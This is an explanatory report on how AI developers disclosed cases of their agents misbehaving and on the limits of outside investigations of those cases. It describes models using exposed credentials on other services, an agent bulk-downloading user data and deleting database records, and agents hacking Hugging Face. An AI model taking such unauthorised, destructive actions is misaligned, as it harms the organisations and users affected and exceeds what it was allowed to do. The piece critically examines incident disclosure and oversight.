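Nearly everything known about these cases comes from organisations describing their own mistakes. They deserve some credit for this, since several victims would otherwise have known nothing. But each organisation decided which records to search, when to publish and how much detail to give.

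First accounts have tended to understate the problem. In late July, OpenAI said it was finding "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations. The larger number covers a wider range of behaviour, so the two statements are consistent, but the first gave little idea of the scale. Details of only a few of the cases are public.

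Anthropic disclosed in July that Opus 4.7 had gained access to a company's database. In a later assessment, Anthropic said the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July disclosure omitted the deletion, which may have been the worst part for the company. Anthropic has published the full transcript of only one of the four cases, saying that publishing others could expose the victims.

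Outside investigators see more, within limits the company agrees to. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but that virtually all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the warnings in May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's response.

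Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that some of its drafting decisions were affected by its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

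METR has since called for deeper investigations that would trace misbehaviour to the training that encouraged it and check whether the developer's fix addresses that cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation of its four cases in which METR will have access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

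Counting published incidents is a poor way to compare companies. A developer that searches millions of records will find more cases than one that searches none, and so will look worse. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for similar breaches there and found none, which is more informative than silence from a company that may not have looked.

The companies also searched mainly their own tests and training runs. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts came largely from these, and the review in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach covered test and training runs. Neither search was designed to find cases where a customer's browser agent bought the wrong thing, or where someone stole data from a mailbox in the way EchoLeak made possible.
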